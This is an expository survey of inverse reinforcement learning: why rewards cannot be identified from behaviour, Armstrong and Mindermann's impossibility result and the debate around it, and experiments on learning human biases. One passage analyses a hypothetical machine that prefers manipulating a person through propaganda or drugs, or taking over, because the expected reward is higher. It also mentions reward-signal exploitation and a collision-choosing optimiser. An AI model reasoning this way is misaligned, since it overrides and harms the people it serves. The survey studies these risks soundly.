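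Measuring how wrong a learned reward is requires a distance between rewards. Euclidean distance, which compares rewards entry by entry, works badly. The two rewards in the table are 13.5 apart by this measure, yet they lead to identical behaviour on the original road. Skalse and Abate use a family of measures that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so two rewards are close only if optimising one of them also does well under the other.

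They use these measures to study how far the true planner can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The deposit example helps explain how a tiny error can have so large an effect. Suppose that the first reward in the table is the true one, and that the driver's discount factor is 0.89 but the observer believes it is 0.9. The policy is still 80% and 50%, because the discount factor makes no difference when V is zero. The observer would count the reward with V = (0, 1,000) among those that fit this policy. That reward contains a deposit that is exactly fair at 0.9, but at 0.89 the deposit is unfair by about 10 units each time the driver enters the fast lane. An assistant that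 plans with this reward and the correct discount factor would almost never enter the fast lane, and if it were already there, it would stay only about once in 33,000 times.

An observer who kept using 0.9 would see nothing wrong, because the two mistakes cancel on the original road. More data would make the estimate of the policy more precise without exposing the error. A penalty on the size of rewards would help here because it would favour a deposit smaller than 1,000, but it would do so without any evidence that the driver's real reward is small. Experiments with wrong behavioural models give some idea of how often such errors occur in practice.

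Learning methods rarely pick a member of the group at random. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate consider a method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some fitting rewards rather than others, and report that most of their analysis still holds under such generalisations. A bias can't remove the ambiguity, because any fixed rule for picking a reward from a policy gives the same answer for all drivers with that policy. If half of them have the first reward in the table and half have the second, the rule is wrong about at least half of them, however long the drivers are observed.

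### How the error shrinks

Real logs are finite, so the observer has to estimate the policy, and here more data do help. After n visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated log π(a|s) is roughly

√((1 − π)/(πn)).

The noisy driver switches out of the slow lane with probability 0.2, so this error is 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 visits, 0.02 after 10,000 and 0.002 after a million. Once the observer has fixed V, the inferred reward for switching has the same error when λ = 1. The two candidate rewards for switching in the table differ by 9 for any n.

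Rare actions take more visits to estimate. If a driver does something once in 1,000 visits, the error after 10,000 visits is still about 0.3, and reducing it to 0.02 takes roughly 2.5 million visits. If the action never occurs in the log, the estimate of its log-probability is minus infinity, and the observer must rely on a prior even for the part of the reward that could in principle be learned from data. Rare actions are often the ones whose rewards matter most, because drivers seldom do very dangerous things.

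Some researchers therefore estimate the *feasible reward set*, the set of all rewards that fit, and postpone choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes this recent shift and studies logs collected in advance, where the learner can't ask the expert about situations that the log leaves out. The set estimated from such a log can be too wide because the expert's policy is uncertain and because the true set itself has one free number for each state. More visits remove only the uncertainty about the policy, and the estimate then converges on the true set.

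A simplicity prior then picks a member of the set, and it may pick the true reward. Suppose that a driver's true reward is short, such as "1 at home, 0 elsewhere", in a world of a million states. The fitting reward with V at zero lists the logarithm of every choice probability, but its description is only a few instructions longer than the true reward's, because a short program can produce the list by running the planner on the true reward and taking logarithms. (When the planner is unknown too, such shortcuts cause the trouble described in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs.) If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the prior favours the true reward by about a billion to one. It would favour the short reward by the same odds if the driver actually ignored the future and had the long list as a reward, and observing more driving on that road would not change those odds.

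## Proofs when the decision rule is unknown

An observer who knows a driver's planner and complete policy still can't determine one number per state in the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as identifying the reward up to a potential that depends on the state. With real people, the observer doesn't know the planner either. People procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, so anyone who infers what they want also has to infer how well they pursue it.

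In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that a person's policy reveals nothing about the reward if the planner could be anything, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. They proved the first claim, but the second rests partly on a conjecture.

### Any reward fits any policy

The setting has finitely many states and actions. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and the person's policy π names one action for every state. The setting favours the observer, who already knows π exactly. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

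For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Observing π therefore rules out no reward, although it does rule out planners that would not produce π under any reward.

That planner is not a believable description of a real driver, but less peculiar planners cause the same problem. A driver who stops at every red light may like safety and plan well, or may love danger but be so timid that they always do what they enjoy least. Amin and Singh reduced ambiguity by observing an agent in other environments, but that can't distinguish these two drivers, because the timid one does what they enjoy least there too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, and observing more tasks does not necessarily remove it.

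They compare the result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the likelihood P(π|R), which depends on the planner.

### Half of the maximum regret

Suppose a machine learns what it can from a person's policy and then acts for that person in a new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, whatever policy the machine adopts, its worst-case regret over all rewards is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

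The proof reverses the sign of the reward. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn under a reward R, and m the lowest. If the machine's policy earns V, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the same policy earns −V and the highest possible total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, choosing the R that maximises it gives the bound.

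With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10. If the machine's policy earns 4 under R, its regret is 6 if R is the true reward and 14 if −R is. A policy that earns 0 has a regret of 10 either way, which is half the maximum. Both R and −R are compatible with the person's policy, so knowing that policy doesn't help the machine choose between them.

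*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the same bound, by the same reversal, for robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In its example, a household robot receives the maximum signal when it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited a sensor. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't avoid the risk by baking cakes instead, because the signal for cakes might be the faulty one.

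The paper appeared at NIPS in 2018 under a new title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In a published review, one reviewer saw little novelty in the regret bound and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution. That seems fair, because a worst-case bound doesn't show that a machine would usually do badly, and a good prior over planners and rewards could make the worst case very unlikely.

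### Short explanations that fit perfectly

The bound is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result that no method can do well in general without assumptions about the problem. The standard answer to such theorems, given in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that they assume all observations are equally likely, which is absurd in real situations. The world has regularities, and a learner that prefers simple hypotheses can exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this answer fails for preferences, because some very short accounts fit the policy perfectly but are useless.

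Let p* and R* be the *intended* pair, the account of a person's rationality and wishes that people would recognise as reasonable. The table compares this pair with four other pairs that produce the same policy.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a machine does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | p* | R* | helps the person |
| Indifferent | follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | anything, since all outcomes are worth the same |
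| Greedy | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | copies the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | avoids whatever the person would do |
| Flipped | reverses the sign of its reward, then applies p* | −R* | works against everything the person wants |

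The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are called the *degenerate pairs*. To compare their lengths with those of other pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the programming language is *c-reasonable*, meaning that each of a few routine operations adds at most c bits to the shortest program for its input. These operations are turning a policy into each of the degenerate pairs, running a planner on a reward to get a policy, and reversing the signs of a planner and a reward together.

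Running any compatible pair produces π, so the shortest program for π is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. Each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than that program, and so at most 2c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. If the shortest program for a driver's policy is a million bits long and c is 100, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the indifferent pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

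The flipped and intended pairs differ in length by at most c bits, however long the intended pair is, because the same operation turns either into the other.

### The conjecture

None of this shows that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. A pair within 200 bits of the minimum can also be far less probable than the shortest pair, since a 200-bit difference under a simplicity prior amounts to odds of about 10⁶⁰ to one. If the intended pair were the shortest, it could therefore still be overwhelmingly more probable than the indifferent pair.

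Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair not to be close to the minimum, which they conjecture. Their reasons are informal: human preferences and biases are very complicated, the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, and philosophers and economists have long looked for, and not found, a simple way to separate people's preferences from their mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper tried to make the argument formal with a *bias function*,

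B(s) = R(s,π(s)) − max R(s,a),

where the maximum runs over all actions a. It is the immediate reward for what the person does in state s, minus the highest immediate reward available there. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 in every state, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 in every state. For the intended pair, it should vary from state to state in a complicated way. A program for the intended pair can be used to compute both π and B. So if B is hard to describe even for someone who already has π, the intended pair must be longer than the program for π alone.

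The formal version assumes that describing π and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing π alone, where C is a constant that limits the length of the routine operations. A NIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification and noted that C might be large. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that B would be complex. But most of the theorem's conclusion comes from the assumption itself. B also counts ordinary foresight as bias. A driver who slows down early gives up some immediate reward to avoid a collision later, and B records this the same way as a mistake.

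### Bob's cigarettes

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which both accounts are plausible, unlike the degenerate pairs. Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective anti-smoking treatment existed. He may value smoking, or he may not value it but smoke because of a powerful addiction, perhaps while denying the health effects or believing that he would relapse whatever he did. Steinhardt and Evans think that a machine assisting Bob should not encourage his habit, for example by offering him cigarettes at random moments.

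The two accounts can fit Bob's behavior equally well, as in this example with invented numbers. In one, smoking is worth 3 units to Bob and he is noisily rational with α = 1, so he takes an available cigarette 95% of the time. In the other, smoking is worth −2, but his planner adds a craving of 5 to that value before he chooses. The total is again 3, so he still takes the cigarette 95% of the time.

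The two accounts predict Bob's behaviour equally well, however long anyone watches him. If the craving takes 12 extra bits to describe, the simplicity prior favours the account in which Bob values smoking by 4,096 to one, and further observation never changes those odds. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL methods wouldn't recover a person's true values even from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios. People choose between the two accounts using their experience of addiction and their understanding of what others value, both of which are hard to write down as formal assumptions.

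A craving term that takes 12 bits might save at least 12 bits elsewhere if it also explained gambling, drinking and other people's failed attempts to quit. But a program could include the same term in the reward instead of the planner, as a list of things that people supposedly value, using about as many bits. More data can show that the term should be included without showing whether it belongs in the planner or the reward.

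Armstrong illustrates the general point with an invented theory of gravity in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short LessWrong post. In this theory, tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish the angel theory from Einstein's, so their relative probability never changes. Einstein's is simpler, so Occam's razor favours it, but the choice doesn't matter for making predictions. The choice between accounts of someone's preferences does matter, because a machine that maximises the reward will behave very differently depending on which account it adopts. A commenter noted that the choice can matter in physics too, since someone who cares about angels might act differently after coming to believe in them.

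Another comment applies this to drugs. A machine could infer that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and does so because of some limitation. It could also infer that people want heroin, since they would behave as if they wanted it after trying it, and that they are mistaken to refuse it now. Each inference fits the behaviour if the machine assumes the right kind of irrationality.

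Even an account with a low prior probability can affect what a machine does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could use propaganda or drugs to make a person pursue a new goal. The machine gives a small probability to the account in which the person would truly value that goal, and it can choose a goal that is very easy to achieve. Suppose the likelier account has a probability of 90%. Ordinary help earns 6 units under either account, while manipulation earns 5.8 under the likelier one and 10 under the other. The expected total for manipulation is 6.22, so the machine prefers it. If the person isn't already fully rational, the machine can gain by taking over even without the unlikely account, since it can make the person pursue their real goal more effectively.

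### The argument applied to physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Armstrong and Mindermann on LessWrong that their argument, if it worked, would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, where L(C) = E. E also has degenerate explanations. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E happens, or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for E, so they are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation. The true laws are complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them after years of trying. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding them.

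He then proposed the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. This is consistent with everything that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. If the shortest program for π works by running p* on R*, the indifferent pair has to contain that program plus a little extra code, so a search in order of length would find the intended pair first. An objection to the hypothesis would need a shorter account of the policy. Complexity alone is not enough, because a messy brain in a varied world will have a complex policy under any account.

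Kokotajlo didn't believe his own hypothesis, but he argued correctly that the paper had given little reason to reject it. His comparison with physics is weaker. One participant noted that physicists can predict events without caring how a program divides them into laws and conditions. Kokotajlo answered that they need the division for counterfactual questions, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the only law is that E happens, the answer is always that nothing would have changed. But physicists can test many such answers by experiment, and the same participant suggested giving a predictor the past record plus a video of the codes being posted, then having it predict what comes next.

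A person's policy includes what they would do in every situation. Armstrong argued that an observer who knew the complete policy would still have to decide which parts of it express preferences, whereas physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could solve their problem. He regarded dividing a policy into a planner and a reward as a way of treating people, like Dennett's intentional stance, rather than a natural fact about the world.

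Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on how brains work. One participant would be astonished if humans had some reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. This participant argued that if many decompositions have about the same length, the intended one is unlikely to be the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that a search by length doesn't pick at random, and that adding a twist to a theory always makes it longer. This reply covers rivals that are modified copies of the intended pair, but an unrelated rival could still be shorter. Kokotajlo also expected future theories of the mind to have many components, with no automatic division into planner and reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

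### Do biases contain extra information?

Armstrong defended the conjecture by comparing programs to compressed files. One file unpacks into the policy, and another unpacks into the same policy plus a large, complicated table of biases. If the table is at least partly independent of the policy, the second file must be larger. The degenerate pairs resemble the smaller file because their bias tables are trivial, and the intended pair resembles the larger one.

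Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the answer. Every way of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks, such as which of several possible programs produced it, but that information doesn't make the shortest program any longer. If the shortest program for the policy already contains p* and R*, adding the table of biases barely lengthens it. Armstrong accepted that a simple method might recover the biases from the policy, but said that someone would have to show this, and that it was evidence against the idea that nobody had found such a method. In a footnote, he gave a way to measure the gap. Let |B| be the length of the shortest program that generates both the policy and the biases. If n programs of length |B| or less generate the policy, identifying the right one takes log₂(n) bits, which is only about 10 bits for a thousand programs.

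Neither side can calculate these lengths, because nobody has the shortest program for a human policy. The failure to find a simple method is therefore weak evidence. But it is hardly stronger evidence for Kokotajlo, who gave no reason to think that the shortest program computes the policy using the intended pair.

Armstrong also suggested why the decomposition seems simple to people. Separating someone's goals from their errors is simple with a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others, but complex without one. People can't switch this ability off, so they underestimate how much code the separation would take. A simplicity prior over programs doesn't include a theory of mind unless someone builds it in.

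He later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy, so an observer needs information from elsewhere. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains much detail that is irrelevant to anyone's beliefs or preferences. That is plausible, but irrelevant detail can't replace the missing information. For example, a record of all Bob's small movements might take billions of bits and still not show whether he values smoking.

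### Two bits and a minus sign

Armstrong said that two bits of information would exclude all the degenerate pairs, but that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would fit the new information. Anyone who excluded those as well would have more or less specified the intended pair by hand.

Some people had suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. But the paper describes a close variant, in which a program splits the states into two groups by some simple rule and uses the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. For a driver, the program could use the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends. About a million rules take 20 bits to write, so there could be about a million such mixtures within roughly 20 bits of each other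 in complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than these.

The flipped pair is a more serious problem because it remains even if the Occam sufficiency hypothesis is true. Armstrong took it as proof that Occam's razor can't find the right preferences. Kokotajlo replied that one could add a similar reversal to any theory in any field, so if the razor failed here, it would fail everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor works in other fields, and that this shows preferences are different.

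Kokotajlo's reply has some force if the flipped pair is the intended one with two minus signs added. If the signs take 10 bits, the prior favours the intended pair by about a thousand to one. But the intended pair might not be the one with the shortest program. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost function, while economists describe people as maximising utility. A program that represents a person as minimising a list of harms is about as long as one that represents them as maximising the absence of those harms. Reversing two signs in a physical theory doesn't matter if its predictions stay the same, but a machine that extracts the list of harms and maximises it will do the opposite of what the person wants.

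### Speed priors

A *speed prior* penalises programs for long running times as well as for length. Kokotajlo thought it might be more suitable for a finite mind, because a pure length prior can favour strange programs. Suppose a universe with fairly simple laws eventually produces beings who simulate our universe and write down one person's policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them might be a very short way to specify the policy, but it would take an enormous time to run.

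Armstrong and Mindermann examine two measures of this kind. Let l be the total length of the programs for the planner and the reward, and t the time they take to produce the policy. The measures are

Kt = l + log t and KT = l + t,

each minimised over all programs for the pair. Under Kt, a run of 10⁶⁰ steps adds only about 200 bits, so a slow program that was thousands of bits shorter would still win. Under KT, the same run adds 10⁶⁰.

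The indifferent pair remains simple under both measures because its planner doesn't use the reward, so it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if written in the obvious way, because its planner has to check the reward of every action, and each check runs the policy again. With ten possible actions, it runs the policy ten times, which adds about 3.3 bits under Kt but could add a great deal under KT.

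Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra time by letting the planner read the reward's source code. If the code has the form "1 if the action is what π prescribes, otherwise 0", the planner runs π once and returns the result. It handles any other reward as usual. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair. For these two pairs, but not for the indifferent pair, the result therefore depends on the extra assumption that planners can read the reward's source code.

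Kokotajlo accepted that the construction works for speed priors and objected only that the intended pair might be the best one under such a prior. This objection is the Occam sufficiency hypothesis with speed included. The hypothesis might be slightly more plausible in this form because brains evolved under limits on time and energy, but a program can be fast without labeling one part as the reward.

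### What people say about their mistakes

One participant in the exchange thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because an observer would have much more evidence than a record of actions, including what people say about their preferences. For example, a person may say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational, or insist that their reward function isn't empty. The participant thought that an account that had to fit such statements could not be degenerate, and that Occam's razor might then work in familiar situations. The participant accepted that the theorem would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but an observer studying an alien from this universe could also use facts about how aliens probably evolved.

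Armstrong answered that a statement is something a person does. The observer has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth, and the record of behaviour doesn't settle that. The planner in the indifferent pair reproduces the whole policy, including every sentence the person would say, so it predicts the remark about exercise perfectly. The remark counts against the pair only if the observer assumes that people's remarks about their own reasons are usually sincere and accurate.

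The proposal can still work, but it relies on that assumption. The assumption may be worth making, since this one claim about honesty would make a vast amount of speech and writing informative. It would also have to allow for exceptions. Kokotajlo mentions someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. One explanation accepts the claim and accounts for each failure separately. A simpler one is that the person wants to be thought generous. Kokotajlo was inclined to think that people do use something like Occam's razor to infer preferences here. But a rule that always preferred the simpler explanation would also conclude that Bob values smoking.

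Looking inside the person has similar limits. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think that her opponent's cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, a reader could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour, but only if the variables meant what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so an observer with a complete brain scan would still need to find out what its parts represent.

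### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption is anything that lets an observer prefer one pair (p,R) to another pair (p′,R′) when p(R) = p′(R′). The easiest way to write one down is as a change to the prior over pairs. For Bob, the change could lower the probability of any account in which people value what they are addicted to.

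Observers often make such assumptions without noticing. Someone who infers a planner and a reward together from data has already excluded most planners by choosing which candidates to consider. Software that recognises actions in a video can also introduce assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the software labels the blow as an action, the blow counts as evidence of what the pilot values, though philosophers and neuroscientists might dispute whether it should.

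They also discuss a more general assumption, that choices tend to reflect people's values better when people have put more effort into them, for instance by consulting experts or trying out the options. If Bob still chose to smoke after months of careful thought, that would be evidence that he values it. Steinhardt and Evans say it is challenging to turn this idea into a safe and practical algorithm. Everitt and colleagues needed a similar kind of assumption for their robots. All their positive results assume a limit on how many states can have a faulty reward signal. Designers may also be able to guarantee that the signal is correct in certain safe states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory.

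Simplicity becomes useful again once some normative assumptions have been made. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of shame and rage. It is simpler to suppose that most incidents of shame have a similar meaning than to interpret each one separately, so an assumption about a few cases can extend to many. They hope that a small set of assumptions would let a machine interpret the rest of human behaviour as people do, although it would still have to reconcile each person's conflicting preferences.

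In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if a machine already understood human concepts, someone might only need to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat this as roughly true. A commenter asked whether Armstrong, who also understands human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions this way. The reply was that he would not, but that the result would be much closer than with other approaches and might be improved. According to the notes for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AIAP*, his research agenda likewise leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for learning preferences.

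Economists make comparable assumptions when they don't know what people believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a policy as the result of a discount factor, a reward and a person's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Many combinations give the same policy, so the policy alone can't identify all three. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In some cases they can assume the reward instead. If they assume that a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, they can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices, given reasonable restrictions on the form of those beliefs. This assumption is easy to accept in a game with known rules, but no such rules exist for Bob.

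Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established and ask how close to human values a machine's values must be. In one of their models, people rate every state of a finite world from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the machine agrees with them on all but a certain fraction of states. If people rate no state as perfect, a single disagreement can lead to catastrophe. In their example, a machine controls two railway switches and shares people's ratings for three of the four settings. It rates the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 1.0 instead of 0, so it will choose the collision if it is a sufficiently powerful optimiser.

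This theorem shows that such a disagreement is possible, not that it is likely, and a slightly wrong normative assumption about Bob need not cause anything so extreme. But the theorem is a reason not to rely on the assumptions alone. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a machine optimises, such as *quantilizers*, which pick an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the best one.

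## Controlled experiments on agents whose goals are known

Nobody can check whether a method has correctly inferred what Bob the smoker values, because there is no independent record of his reward function. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers asking volunteers to report their reward functions along with their behaviour. But the experimenter would still have to guess which biases had affected the reports, and wouldn't notice a wrong guess. The experimenter also can't choose which biases a volunteer has.

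Researchers usually score an inference method by testing it on a simulated person. They write down a reward function, run a planner on it to produce behaviour, give that behaviour to the method, and check the inferred reward against the original. Many of these experiments use gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square. Some researchers compare the two reward functions directly, others measure how much true reward an agent earns by maximising the inferred one, and others count how many of the original agent's actions the method predicts. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

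### How far ahead the agent looks

To infer a reward, a programmer has to assume how far ahead the agent looks, which in most of the theory means choosing a discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that assuming a shorter horizon than the agent's true one often gives better results, even if the programmer knows the true one.

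They attribute this to the horizon's effect on how many policies a reward can induce. If γ is 0, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If γ is close to 1, a distant reward can make almost any route optimal, so a method with little data has many more ways to overfit. In a suitably connected world of 100 states and nine actions, they count one possible optimal policy at γ = 0 and about 10⁹¹ as γ approaches 1. This count assumes that, in each state, the same action is immediately best under every reward compared. Without that restriction, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else would make any policy optimal at every γ, so the horizon would not limit the number of policies.

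Xu and colleagues turn the idea into a bound on regret. With N observations, a true discount factor γ₀ and a policy class Π_γ, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2R_max/(1−γ)² · √(log(|S||Π_γ|/2δ)/2N) + R_max(γ₀−γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ)).

The first term covers errors in the reward from too little data and grows with γ. The second covers the loss from planning with the wrong horizon and disappears when γ reaches γ₀. An intermediate γ might therefore do best. The proof is less convincing than the idea, because the appendix derives an error threshold that grows with √N, while the theorem requires one that shrinks. The bound is also loose. With γ₀ at 0.99, the regret can't exceed 100 times R_max anyway, and at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90 times R_max.

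The experiments are better evidence. They used four kinds of task, with ten random environments of each kind. Two were gridworlds with a few goal squares, one with 100 squares and the other with 225. The other two had 100 squares and ten coloured objects, whose colours determined the rewards. The agent's true discount factor was 0.99. Xu and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL, with a true horizon of 20 steps, and a version of Ng and Russell's original method. The score was the number of squares where the best action under the inferred reward differed from the expert's.

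In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the horizon with the fewest errors was shorter than the true one. With very little data, the best horizon was fairly long, because looking ahead let the method extend what it had learned to nearby unobserved squares. The best horizon was much shorter with a moderate amount of data, then gradually lengthened as data increased. This later lengthening fits the statistical theory, in which larger samples justify more complex hypotheses, but the long horizon at the start doesn't fit the bound, which favours the shortest horizons when data are scarcest.

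Xu and colleagues chose the horizon by cross-validation. For each of 20 discount factors, they inferred a reward from 80% of the observations and tested its predictions on the other 20%. The discount factor that predicted best did almost as well as one chosen with access to the expert's action on every square. Data can therefore determine how strongly to prefer simple explanations, at least when the aim is to predict actions.

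More data made the inferred policies agree with the expert's. The score doesn't measure whether the inferred rewards matched the true one, and a short horizon gives some reason to doubt that they did. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps to a goal worth 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.82 at the start of the walk, but at 0.5 it is worth about a millionth. A method that assumes 0.5 can reproduce the walk more easily by placing small rewards along the path, and a reader might then think the agent liked the path. With plentiful data, the version of Ng and Russell's method made few errors even at very short horizons, because it could match the expert step by step. Xu and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that plain copying can beat IRL when data are ample.

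### Learning the planner together with the reward

In these tests the expert was perfectly rational, and the method assumed it was. The impossibility results show that a method can't drop all assumptions about the planner, but not how many it needs in practice. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They replaced the assumed planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network's layers imitate value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly updates each square's value from those of its neighbours. Because the network is differentiable, training can adjust either the planner or the reward until the output matches the observed policy.

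Shah and colleagues first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily from one map to the next, but not the flipped pair, in which the demonstrator minimises the reverse of their real reward on every map. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one method, the experimenter knows the true reward for some tasks and learns the planner from those first. In the other, the demonstrator is assumed to be close to optimal, so the experimenter first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the planner and reward together.

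The demonstrators moved around random maps of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which had a non-zero reward. One agent was optimal and one was short-sighted. Two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw its own future temptations. The last two were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The experimenters gave each method 8,000 demonstrated policies and averaged the results over ten runs. For the method with known rewards, 7,000 of the policies came with their rewards, and the method had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

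The table shows what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner earns when it uses the inferred reward. The last column instead shows what share of the demonstrator's actions the inferred planner and reward together predict after the experimenters move the walls.

| Method | Reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
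|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates optimal agents | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that imitates noisily rational agents | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and reward learned together, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and reward learned together, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

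On average, both ways of learning the planner did better than assuming a fixed one. Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because using a network instead of an exact planner lost more performance than the learning gained. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, but not for the average over all twelve, because the exact planner earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisily rational.

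The last column bears on Wentworth's argument. The pair learned without a near-optimal start predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best, but its reward was almost worthless when maximised. The exact planner had nearly the opposite result, though ties may explain part of its low accuracy, since several actions are often equally good. Anyone who chose a method by its predictions on new maps would have chosen the one with the least useful reward for this demonstrator.

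That useless reward must have contained some information, because the planner learned jointly with it could still predict what the demonstrator would do after the walls moved. Apparently, training had encoded the reward in a form that the learned planner could use, but in which large numbers no longer marked the squares the demonstrator wanted to reach. The reward earned was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that an optimal planner could not use this encoding, whichever agent it came from.

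The near-optimal start is a normative assumption, and it worked, but it affects only where the search begins. The method then minimises a loss that measures how poorly the planner and reward fit the observed policies, plus a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. The loss has no term for being close to optimal, so a more thorough search for the best fit might end further from the demonstrator's goal. The experiment doesn't test this, and it doesn't show what more data would do, because it always used 8,000 demonstrations.

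### When the bias is known, and when it is wrong

Chan and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the method the exact planner, bias included, to find out how much a biased agent's behaviour could reveal about its reward in the best case. Their main test used 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each. The reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidates. The method received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. A uniform distribution over the 64 candidates gives a log loss of 4.16.

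At their best settings, seven of the eight biases the researchers tested made agents more informative than perfectly rational ones, and the advantage grew with the length of the record. The exception was a bias in how agents perceive gains and losses. The researchers had expected perfectly rational agents to be the most informative. The most informative bias was strong optimism, which made an agent overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

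In a small icy gridworld, a short-sighted agent's path can reveal more about the rewards than a rational agent's path. A large reward lies beyond a hole, and a smaller one lies close by. The rational agent always takes the detour to the large reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. The short-sighted agent goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so its path reveals which value is correct.

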